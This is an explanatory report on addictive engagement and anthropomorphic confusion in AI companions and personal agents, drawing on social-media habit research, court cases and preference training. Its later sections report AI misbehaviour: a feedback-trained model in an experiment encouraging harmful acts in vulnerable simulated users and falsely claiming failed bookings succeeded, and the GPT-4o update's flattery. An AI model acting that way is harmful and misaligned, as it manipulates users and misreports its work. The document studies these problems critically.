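# Addictive engagement and the blurring of virtual and real interaction in personal AI agents

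## Personal AI agents and the two ethical problems they raise

A personal AI agent is an AI system that serves one user over time, keeps a memory of that user and may take actions on the user's behalf. Almost all run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Engineers often use the word "agent" more narrowly. In the glossary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reserves the term for systems that complete multi-step actions for someone. The broader sense is more useful for questions about habit and attachment, because a system that only talks can raise them as easily as one that books flights. Those questions concern two problems, overuse and confusion about what the user is dealing with.

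### Three kinds of product

Companion apps are products sold mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Replika and Character.AI are the best known. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) also names Nomi and Chai, and describes the typical app as combining a language model with some scripted dialogue and conversing through text, voice and images.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude come with no such role. Their makers market them for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing code, and some people also use them for companionship.

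Agents that act for the user reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Meta says it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for them (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Associated Press). OpenAI followed later that month with "dots", which can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) noted that Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after its launch, and thought most people had no idea yet what to do with an agent.

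These labels reflect how systems are marketed and don't closely match how people use them. In *All too human?*, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin uses the term "indirect" social AI for systems that people use to meet social needs, though they were built for something else. When he wrote, ChatGPT could keep track of only a limited amount of a long conversation, and he judged it a poor fit for a lasting relationship. Long-term memory has since removed much of that obstacle. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes people who create companions inside general-purpose chatbots and then work to recover them each time the company changes the platform.

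Companions and assistants also share much of their machinery. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. Both groups relied on a stored memory, a timer that runs the model while the user is away, and a way to message the user first. Assistants used these parts to carry a task from one day to the next. Companions more often stored the model's inferences about the user and the relationship, wrote notes about the agent's own day while the user was away, and treated the relationship itself as enough reason to send a message. The researchers did not run the software and could not see the code of closed commercial products, so Replika or Muse may work differently. Even so, their comparison makes it hard to think of companionship as a separate technology.

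Ordinary users can make the switch themselves. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had set up their own companions on general-purpose models. Nine described their companion as a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience when they started.

An AI agent's ability to act in the world may make it even more engaging. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues point out in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) that such an agent could buy its user a present on a special occasion, or "be present" at a graduation through the user's smart glasses. A product first used for errands could become more like a companion.

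### How many people use AI for company

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a survey of 2,028 UK adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They conducted it in the spring of 2025, before a four-week trial in which the same people talked to chatbots of varying warmth. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people were more likely to have done so, and heavy users of AI were more likely by a factor of eleven.

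Most of this happened on general-purpose products. 68% used a system like ChatGPT, and 5% used one designed for companionship. AISI, which published the same survey, says these percentages cover only people who reported any such use, and that respondents could select several products. Companion apps therefore reached about 2% of the whole sample.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 33% figure. First, the question is broad, so the figure includes both people who once asked ChatGPT how to get over a break-up and people with an AI partner. Second, Kirk and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. They matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race, but people on such a site are still likely to be more comfortable with computers than the general population.

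A later survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), gives some idea of the size of the problem. It also used Prolific, and 93% of the 2,002 adults questioned in December 2025 had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that the paper cites. If people on Prolific are that much more likely than the public to use chatbots, the share of British adults who turned to AI for company or comfort in 2025 was probably well below a third.

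Enock and Margetts also asked people who use chatbots at least weekly what they do with them. About nine in ten used them for practical tasks at least occasionally, 31% for personal and emotional support, 25% for deep conversation and 14% for role-play. The two surveys disagree about companion apps. A fifth of the later sample had used one at some point, ten times the share that the earlier survey implies. The later survey counted any past use, while the earlier one counted only use for company in the past year. Nearly a third of the later survey's companion users had also tried one only once or twice, but these differences do not fully explain the gap. Respondents may have understood the word "companion" differently. The size of the companion-app audience is therefore uncertain, and the claim that most emotional use happens on general-purpose products rests mainly on the earlier survey.

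### Overuse and confusion

Overuse means use that exceeds what the person would choose on reflection, so hours alone do not determine it. A housebound man who talks to Replika for two hours every evening, and is glad of it when he thinks it over, is not overusing it. A student is overusing the app if she opens it to ask one question, closes it at two in the morning for the third night running, and wishes she had gone to bed. Psychologists describe one way this can happen by distinguishing wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually move together, but a person can keep pursuing something that pleases them less and less.

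Confusion is a mistaken belief about what the system is, what it feels or what the relationship amounts to. A user may believe that the program is conscious, misses them, or is loyal to them as a friend would be. A milder form is taking the system's praise as an independent opinion when it would have praised almost anyone. Talking as if the program had feelings is not in itself confusion. Shevlin distinguishes "ironic" attributions, which resemble the way people discuss a character in a novel, from sincere ones, and only the sincere kind involves a mistake. He thinks many Replika users' own accounts suggest that they are sincere, though he grants that there is no sharp line between the two. Among the weekly chatbot users whom Enock and Margetts questioned, 5% found the exchanges "completely human-like", 12% found them not human-like at all, and most were somewhere in between.

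Each problem can occur without the other. Someone can lose whole evenings to a chatbot with no illusions about it, while someone else spends ten minutes a week with a program they believe loves them. But confusion can drive overuse. Shevlin gives the example of a user who is convinced that Replika returns their feelings and is therefore more at risk of putting it ahead of human friends. The developer's involvement makes this a matter of ethics as well as personal habit. Gabriel and colleagues observe that a conversation between a person and an AI always involves the developer as a third party, whose goals may not match the user's.

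Suppose a nurse comes home from a late shift and tells her AI assistant about an argument with her manager. It replies immediately, even though it is one in the morning and she would not call a friend. It mentions last month's argument without prompting, asks about her sister's wedding, and assures her that she handled the manager well. Within a few weeks she opens the app before taking her coat off, and she keeps meaning to call her friend but doesn't. She also starts to feel that the assistant is on her side and would be sorry if she stopped using it. Its constant availability made the habit easy and looked like devotion, its memory saved her from explaining everything again and made it seem to know her, and its warm tone brought her back and gave her a reason to think somebody cared.

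Memory has attracted the strongest claims of these features. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that a private shared history can lead a user to see a generic tool as an irreplaceable "someone". That may be true for some people over long periods, but memory on its own changed rather little in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. All three features are also useful to the nurse, so simply removing them can't fix the problem.

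### ELIZA

This kind of confusion is much older than language models. The first recorded case of people confiding in a simple program involved ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote between 1964 and 1966. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for research into conversation between humans and machines, not a companion or even a chatbot.

Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* how the program worked. The program scanned the typed sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence to a template and rearranged the words into a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it picked out "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and put a stock phrase in front to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled any other verb the same way. If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed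 earlier.

The script that made ELIZA famous imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the question has a purpose, and Weizenbaum wrote that this assumption helps the speaker to keep "his sense of being heard and understood".

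IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that students and colleagues who tried Weizenbaum's program told it about troubles in their lives, and that their sense of intimacy lasted even after he explained the mechanism to them. His secretary had watched him build the program over many months, yet she still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. This evidence is anecdotal, but the women whom Feng and colleagues interviewed sixty years later gave a similar account. They had installed the timers and prompts themselves and understood them, but still felt that their agents were making their own choices. Telling people how the system works may therefore do less to dispel such feelings than one would expect.

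Overuse hardly came up with ELIZA. People reached it by electric typewriter, on a shared mainframe where computing time was scarce.

### The terms of the debate

Users anthropomorphise an AI agent when they attribute human feelings, intentions or awareness to it. Relationship-seeking behaviour is the AI's use of simulated feeling, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment to build a bond with the user. Kirk and colleagues also include humour and claims of lived experience, such as having been on holiday.

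Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is accurate or warranted. It seems to accompany warmth. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and its average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting they tested to 88.6% at the warmest. In the worst cases, a long exchange becomes a delusional spiral, in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief step by step.

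One suspected source of both behaviours is preference training. Developers collect judgements about which of several replies people prefer, then adjust the model towards replies that people, or a second model that imitates their judgements, rate highly. Gabriel and colleagues regard this as a promising way to bring a system closer to what people want. Kirk and colleagues object that the ratings usually come from brief, isolated exchanges, while people use the product for months. A reply that people rate highly in one exchange can still serve them poorly when they hear it repeatedly over a long period.

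Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, messages sent and days returned. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a product's behaviour to raise those numbers. Critics mainly object that these numbers can't be used to tell the housebound man from the student.

A habit is behaviour that a familiar cue triggers with little thought, as when the nurse reaches for her phone at the front door. Habit-forming design makes use automatic or hard to stop, whatever the user would choose on reflection. It may or may not involve dark patterns, which are design features that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

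Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the AI and distress at being separated from it. AISI saw apparent signs of it in a Reddit forum for Character.AI users, where many posts during service outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. Behavioural addiction is more serious. It is the compulsive pursuit of an activity, without a drug, that continues despite serious harm to the person's life. Kirk and colleagues describe such severe dependency as rare, and place heavy phone and social media use among the milder and more common cases, where the activity crowds out sleep, exercise or friends. They also cite a survey in which half of Americans said they were addicted to their phones, a much looser use of the word.

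## What social media, games and phones showed about habit-forming design

Designers of feeds, games and gambling machines spent decades learning how to keep people at a screen. Much of the concern about personal AI agents draws on that history, so it matters which parts are well supported by evidence.

### How a design builds a habit

Habits begin as actions that bring a reward, and with enough repetition they can persist even when they conflict with the person's goals, as Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) note in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*. Anyone who wants to create a habit therefore has to make the early repetitions likely, and digital products do this in four steps.

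A habit starts with a cue, such as a buzzing phone or a red number on an icon. After some weeks the notification is hardly necessary, because boredom, waiting in line or the sound of the alarm clock has also become a cue. The action that follows is easy, usually a tap or a swipe, so the user has little time to reconsider.

The user then gets a reward they can't predict. Opening the app may bring a message from a friend, a very funny video or nothing of interest. Laboratory animals that get food for only some lever presses tend to keep pressing long after the food stops, because they are used to runs of presses without food. Some video games sell unpredictable rewards directly, as "loot boxes" with random prizes.

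The last step is to remove the points where people would naturally stop. People decide whether to go on when they reach the final page of a newspaper or the closing credits of a television episode. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom, and autoplay starts the next video when one ends, so people continue unless they decide to stop.

Slot machines combine all four. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years among gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she describes how manufacturers replaced levers with buttons and coins with credits, so that players had less reason to pause between bets. Many of the regular players she met no longer expected to win, or even cared much about winning. They wanted to stay in what they called the "machine zone", where they lost track of time and forgot their worries. This is wanting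 without much liking, and it suggests that the unbroken rhythm may matter as much as the random prize. Such interviews can't show how far the machines created the compulsion and how far they attracted people already prone to it.

### Likes and posting

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people respond to likes as rats respond to food they get by pressing a lever. Rats press faster when food comes at a higher rate, because they miss more food with each pause. In the model, people who post pictures face a similar tradeoff, since posting again quickly takes effort but waiting means going without likes. In the simplest form of such a model, the effort is C/τ and the reward missed by waiting is R̄τ, where τ is the time until the next post, C reflects how much effort posting takes, and R̄ is the average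 rate of reward. The total is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄), so people should post sooner when they get more likes or when posting takes less effort.

The researchers fitted their model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. On Instagram, it did better than a model without learning for about 70% of users. When a user's recent rate of likes was high, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter. Something else might raise both likes and enthusiasm, so the team also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes on a mock platform. Participants took about 11% longer between posts when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19.

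The experiment is good evidence that likes encourage posting. It gives less support to the popular comparison between social media and slot machines, because the number of likes varied at random in both conditions and only the average differed. Nobody received predictable rewards, so the experiment could not show whether unpredictable rewards encourage posting more than predictable ones.

Turner and colleagues compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users posted. The best models combined reward learning with plain repetition, in which people keep to their recent pace however many likes they get. Frequent posters relied more on repetition, though the association was weak. "Habit" here means only a steady pace, so someone who posts every morning on purpose would look as habitual as someone who can't stop. The researchers found no relationship between their measures of habit or reward learning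 and how happy people said they were. They suggest that changing the interface may work better than changing the rewards when use is habitual.

### How much of the use is unwanted

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song examined whether people would rather use these products less, which neither study above did. They define addiction as the combination of habit formation, where use today raises demand tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

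To test for habit formation, the economists paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Without habit formation, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

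To test for self-control problems, researchers gave a second random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not immediately override a limit they had reached. In this group, 78% set limits that constrained their use and still had them in the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool, which someone who already uses an app exactly as much as they intend would have no reason to want.

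The 22-minute figure leaves out the effect of habit. A person who scrolls less tonight will want to scroll slightly less tomorrow, so the reductions accumulate. When the economists included habit in their model, they estimated that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, if nobody had self-control problems. This estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. It also comes from volunteers in 2020, early in the pandemic, although it rose when the economists reweighted the sample to resemble the country's population.

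People varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems added less than ten minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The housebound man who enjoys his evenings with Replika is closer to the first group, while the student still typing at two in the morning is closer to the second.

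Participants predicted their own behavior fairly well. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%, and people who received the bonus correctly predicted that its effect would outlast the payments. Expecting this did little to change their use before the payments began. The experiment can't identify which app features are to blame, because the economists changed the price of use and offered limits but didn't change the apps themselves.

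### Whether using less makes people happier

People can overuse something and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems on social media at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion to its users.

The largest experiment on mood tested the effect of leaving a platform altogether. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid about a quarter of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one week. Relative to the one-week groups, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the six-week Facebook group and 0.041 in the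 six-week Instagram group. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological interventions.

People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and those who left Facebook spent most of it on them. The experiment therefore mainly compared these platforms with other phone apps, and shows little about what would happen if people spent less time on their phones. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

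Smaller trials often report larger benefits. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pooled 35 experiments with 7,160 people, mostly of college age, who typically cut down on social media for one to three weeks. Depressive symptoms improved by 0.22 standard deviations and wellbeing by 0.36, but results differed widely between trials. Participants in such trials can easily guess what the researchers expect them to report. The large deactivation experiment reduced this problem by having its control group deactivate too.

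Other reviews reached different conclusions. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covered only people who gave up social media completely and found no significant effect on good mood, bad mood or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed an earlier review that had also found no effect, objecting that it had ignored how long each intervention lasted. The average benefit of a few weeks' restriction is probably small, and nobody has measured the effects of years of use in this way.

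In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues reported that students became less lonely when they limited their use of three apps to ten minutes each per day. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes a recent attempt by Andrea Howard, a psychologist at Carleton University, and her students to repeat this with 644 iPhone users under 30. They found no benefit, but hardly anyone had followed the instructions. Of the 346 people with a time limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed below 30 minutes a day for even a week. In a further study with a one-hour limit and daily reminders, more than half of those assigned to cut back never met the target in 21 days.

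In *Digital Addiction*, by contrast, people cut down after choosing their own limits, which the software enforced by blocking the app. Howard's participants mostly had to rely on willpower to keep to somebody else's limit, on phones that were as tempting as before. The projects differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that telling people to stop is a weak remedy even when they are able to stop.

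### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Psychologists who use the word often rely on six components that Mark Griffiths set out in 2005:

- **Salience:** the activity dominates a person's thoughts and day.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to feel better or to feel less.
- **Tolerance:** it takes more and more to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** being unable to do it causes distress or irritability.
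- **Conflict:** it damages work, relationships or other things the person values.
- **Relapse:** the person goes back to it after trying to stop.

Someone who showed all six would be in serious trouble, but surveys often report people who show just one. In the *Digital Addiction* sample, 84% often or always had at least one sign that the economists classed as moderate, and 41% had at least one classed as severe. More than 70% checked their phone immediately on waking, which counted as a moderate sign. Having at least one moderate sign is too common to distinguish a disorder from ordinary phone use.

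The official diagnostic manuals classify only some compulsive behaviours as disorders. The World Health Organization listed gaming disorder as a medical condition in 2018. The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no such diagnosis for social media.

*Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) separates the minority whose use causes distress or impairs their lives from the much larger number who struggle with distraction every day. It cites a survey in which 64% of smartphone users felt they overused their devices and 60% wanted to change their habits. For most people who struggle with distraction, "habit" seems a better word than "addiction". Someone who believes they are an addict may conclude that they need treatment or total abstinence, when muting notifications or setting an enforced limit might be enough. But calling every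 case a habit makes light of the few who keep losing sleep, jobs or friends and still can't stop.

The economists' definition doesn't require serious harm, so it doesn't settle the question. Their 31% is a share of time spent on the apps, not the share of users who are addicts.

### The verdicts and the Meta settlement

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers got around Section 230, the US federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, by arguing that the design itself was defective. They compared infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications to a "digital casino". The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and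 said her therapist had never noted social media as a cause of her problems.

Half of the award was punitive damages, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In June the judge refused a new trial, noting that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies plan to appeal. The case was a test for about 2,000 others, and people suing AI companies now make similar arguments about design.

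A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety, including the danger from child predators. That case was less directly about habit. In August the judge ordered another $567 million and capped use by people under 18 at 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. He did not restrict infinite scroll or autoplay because Meta's competitors use them too, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal.

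The most far-reaching outcome was a settlement. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, ending a trial in Oakland over claims by nearly every state, as Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*. The changes to Facebook and Instagram target several of the steps that build a habit:

- Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across the two apps, which only a parent can lift, according to Zahn, Katersky and colleagues (2026), in *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case*.
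- Compulsory pauses interrupt them after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, which puts back some of the stopping points. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* lists these terms.
- The apps lock teenagers out overnight and hide like counts by default. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) says Meta has six months to make the changes.

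If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube take similar steps, the daily limit falls to one hour, according to KTVU's *See list*. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reports that time spent messaging or watching long videos doesn't count towards the limit. A rule designed for feeds can therefore fail to cover conversation.

None of this settles the scientific dispute. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether one woman's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, and whether defective design had caused her distress. It did not have to find that she met the criteria for an addiction, or estimate how many other children the design harms or how badly. A settlement is even weaker evidence of cause and effect, because a company may pay just to avoid the risk of losing.

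The verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the experiments. An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could include severe harm to a few people and none to most, and the experiments mostly involved adults, whereas this plaintiff began as a small child. It is harder to separate the effects of design from those of content. A judge can tell a jury to ignore what was in the feed, but someone who deactivates Instagram loses both the scrolling and the pictures, so the deactivation experiments don't show which one affected their mood.

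The trial did make public evidence that outside researchers rarely see. One internal Meta memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Documents like this show what a company knew about its users' habits, but not whether those habits caused depression.

### What a conversational agent shares with a feed

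Agents can use the same cues. They run on the same phones, can send notifications, and can mention something the user said last week. Replying is easy, although typing a sentence takes more effort than swiping. Speaking to the agent instead reduces that difference.

A friendly assistant is less like a slot machine than a feed is, because its rewards are far more dependable. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a dull answer one day and a delightful one the next, but a nurse who comes home from a late shift can expect sympathy every time. This dependability doesn't necessarily make the habit weaker. In the model that Lindström and colleagues tested, behaviour speeds up when the average rate of reward is high, even if the reward is not a surprise.

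Conversations with an agent also lack some natural stopping points. Friends get tired, run out of things to say or have to leave, while a chatbot can always produce another reply and often ends it with a question. But an ordinary chatbot waits for the user to write, so each turn leaves a short pause in which the user can stop. Infinite scroll and autoplay were designed to remove such pauses, and an agent that sends messages unprompted shortens them.

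The biggest difference from social media is that a private chat with an agent involves no other people. It has no public like count and no classmates' holiday photographs to compare oneself with, and one person's use doesn't give their friends a reason to stay. Leaving an agent also doesn't cut someone off from friends, as leaving Instagram can. Losing the agent itself is a minor inconvenience for a person who uses it to book trains, but a more serious loss for one of the women who described theirs as a romantic partner.

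## How training and revenue can push an assistant towards engagement

Social media companies made feeds hard to put down partly by testing changes and keeping those that increased use. An assistant can gradually become addictive too, even if nobody intends it, because its developers train it on people's reactions.

### How preference training works

Developers usually start by training a language model on examples of good answers. They then refine its behaviour with preference training, which has four steps:

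1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt.
2. People compare the replies and choose the better one. Some companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts these judgements by giving each reply a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%.
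4. The developers adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely, usually through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Then they repeat the process with new replies.

Suppose the nurse tells her assistant about the argument with her manager. The assistant can tell her she was right, or point out that the manager had a fair complaint. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the first reply, the reward model will score it about 0.4 points higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest, rather than towards reproducing the 60–40 split. Developers limit this push with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

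In the standard version, full training multiplies the odds of the first reply by e^(0.4/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an assistant that initially gave each reply half the time would end up reassuring her about 98% of the time. The numbers are invented to show how a mild preference among raters can become near-constant behaviour in the product.

### What a quick rating misses

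*Position* (2026) argues that ratings from a single session reward whatever soothes the user in the moment, even when disagreement or some discomfort would help more in the long run. The raters who liked the reassuring reply never learn how the nurse's next meeting with her manager went. They also don't hear the same tone for weeks, and the appeal of warmer models faded during the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

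Thumbs-up clicks are also a biased signal. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied them while training the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained on those clicks would favour long answers over asking what the user meant. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

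The team tried five such signals. The one with the longest time window recorded whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, so it could not reflect anything that happened to the user a month later.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how bad the results of training on user feedback could get. They started with a small model that had already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its conversations with simulated users. Other language models played the users, and the researchers set some of them up to reward harmful replies.

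Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in therapy-style chats when the user seemed to want that. In another task, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users rated it poorly when it mentioned the error, and it began telling them the booking had gone through.

In one version, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful replies. Their background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes on everyone else suggested independence. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people, but treating the two groups differently earned the highest total score. The result held when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

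The obvious safeguards were disappointing. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking people out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, partly because tests that sample typical users rarely include the few whom the model treats badly.

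The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce targeted harm. It can't show how often this happens in commercial products, because no real users took part and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. Later experience at two companies supports the general warning. OpenAI had problems with signals from its users in April 2025. Nie and colleagues later found that signals from Meta's users were too easy to exploit as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and used them only to help select training examples.

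### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a main model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

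The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

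This explanation fits what Williams and colleagues found, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data in either account, so it is hard to say how much that signal contributed.

OpenAI's checks before launch also failed. Its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it required before launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries,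 adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model and lost the argument.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over problems with personality or honesty even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

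The first account included a promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should be a better guide than a click after one reply. But someone can be satisfied for months with an assistant that flatters them, especially if the flattery affects their judgement.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

OpenAI's A/B tests also look at usage patterns, which may seem more objective than a thumbs-up. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how inferring what people want from what they do can mislead a company, even one that only wants to make its users happy.

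Their model treats each person as two decision-makers. An impulsive side takes the next item whenever it appeals, like someone absent-mindedly emptying a bowl of potato chips. A reflective side decides whether to open the product at all, and gets to decide whether to stay only when the impulsive side isn't interested. The researchers count the reflective side's preferences as what the person really wants. Four quantities then determine how a session goes:

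- v is the average value of an item while the person still wants to be there.
- W is the value of spending that time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the probability that the impulsive side takes the next item regardless.

The average length of a session, which the company can measure, is T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p). Its average net value, which the company can't measure, is S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p). In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session the person wants, and the second covers the rest, when they gain nothing from the product and lose the time. Raising either q or p makes sessions longer, but raising q makes them better and raising p makes them worse.

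A company that chooses between versions of an assistant by time spent can pick the one that is worse for users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minute of conversation is worth 1.2 to a user for as long as she wants it, and a minute of doing something else is worth 0.2. With version A, she talks for 10 minutes and stops, for a net value of 10 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 10. Version B adds hooks, such as a tempting question at the end of each reply, that keep her there for 15 more minutes she doesn't want. She loses 0.2 for each of those minutes, so the net value falls to 10 − (15 × 0.2) = 7, but the company will pick B because the session lasts 25 minutes instead of 10.

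A hypothetical version C is simply more useful and holds her interest for the full 25 minutes, for a net value of 25. B and C look identical when measured by time spent.

Counting return visits doesn't solve the problem, because she still gains 7 from each session with B and so has a reason to come back. If the company keeps strengthening the hooks, she will keep returning until the unwanted part reaches 50 minutes and cancels out the whole benefit, and she will quit if it gets any longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a company can change only p, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

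The model was designed with feeds in mind, and it assumes that people can accurately estimate what they gain from a visit. It also leaves out how past use changes what people want later, so it doesn't account for users with a strong habit, who might keep coming back even after the benefit has gone.

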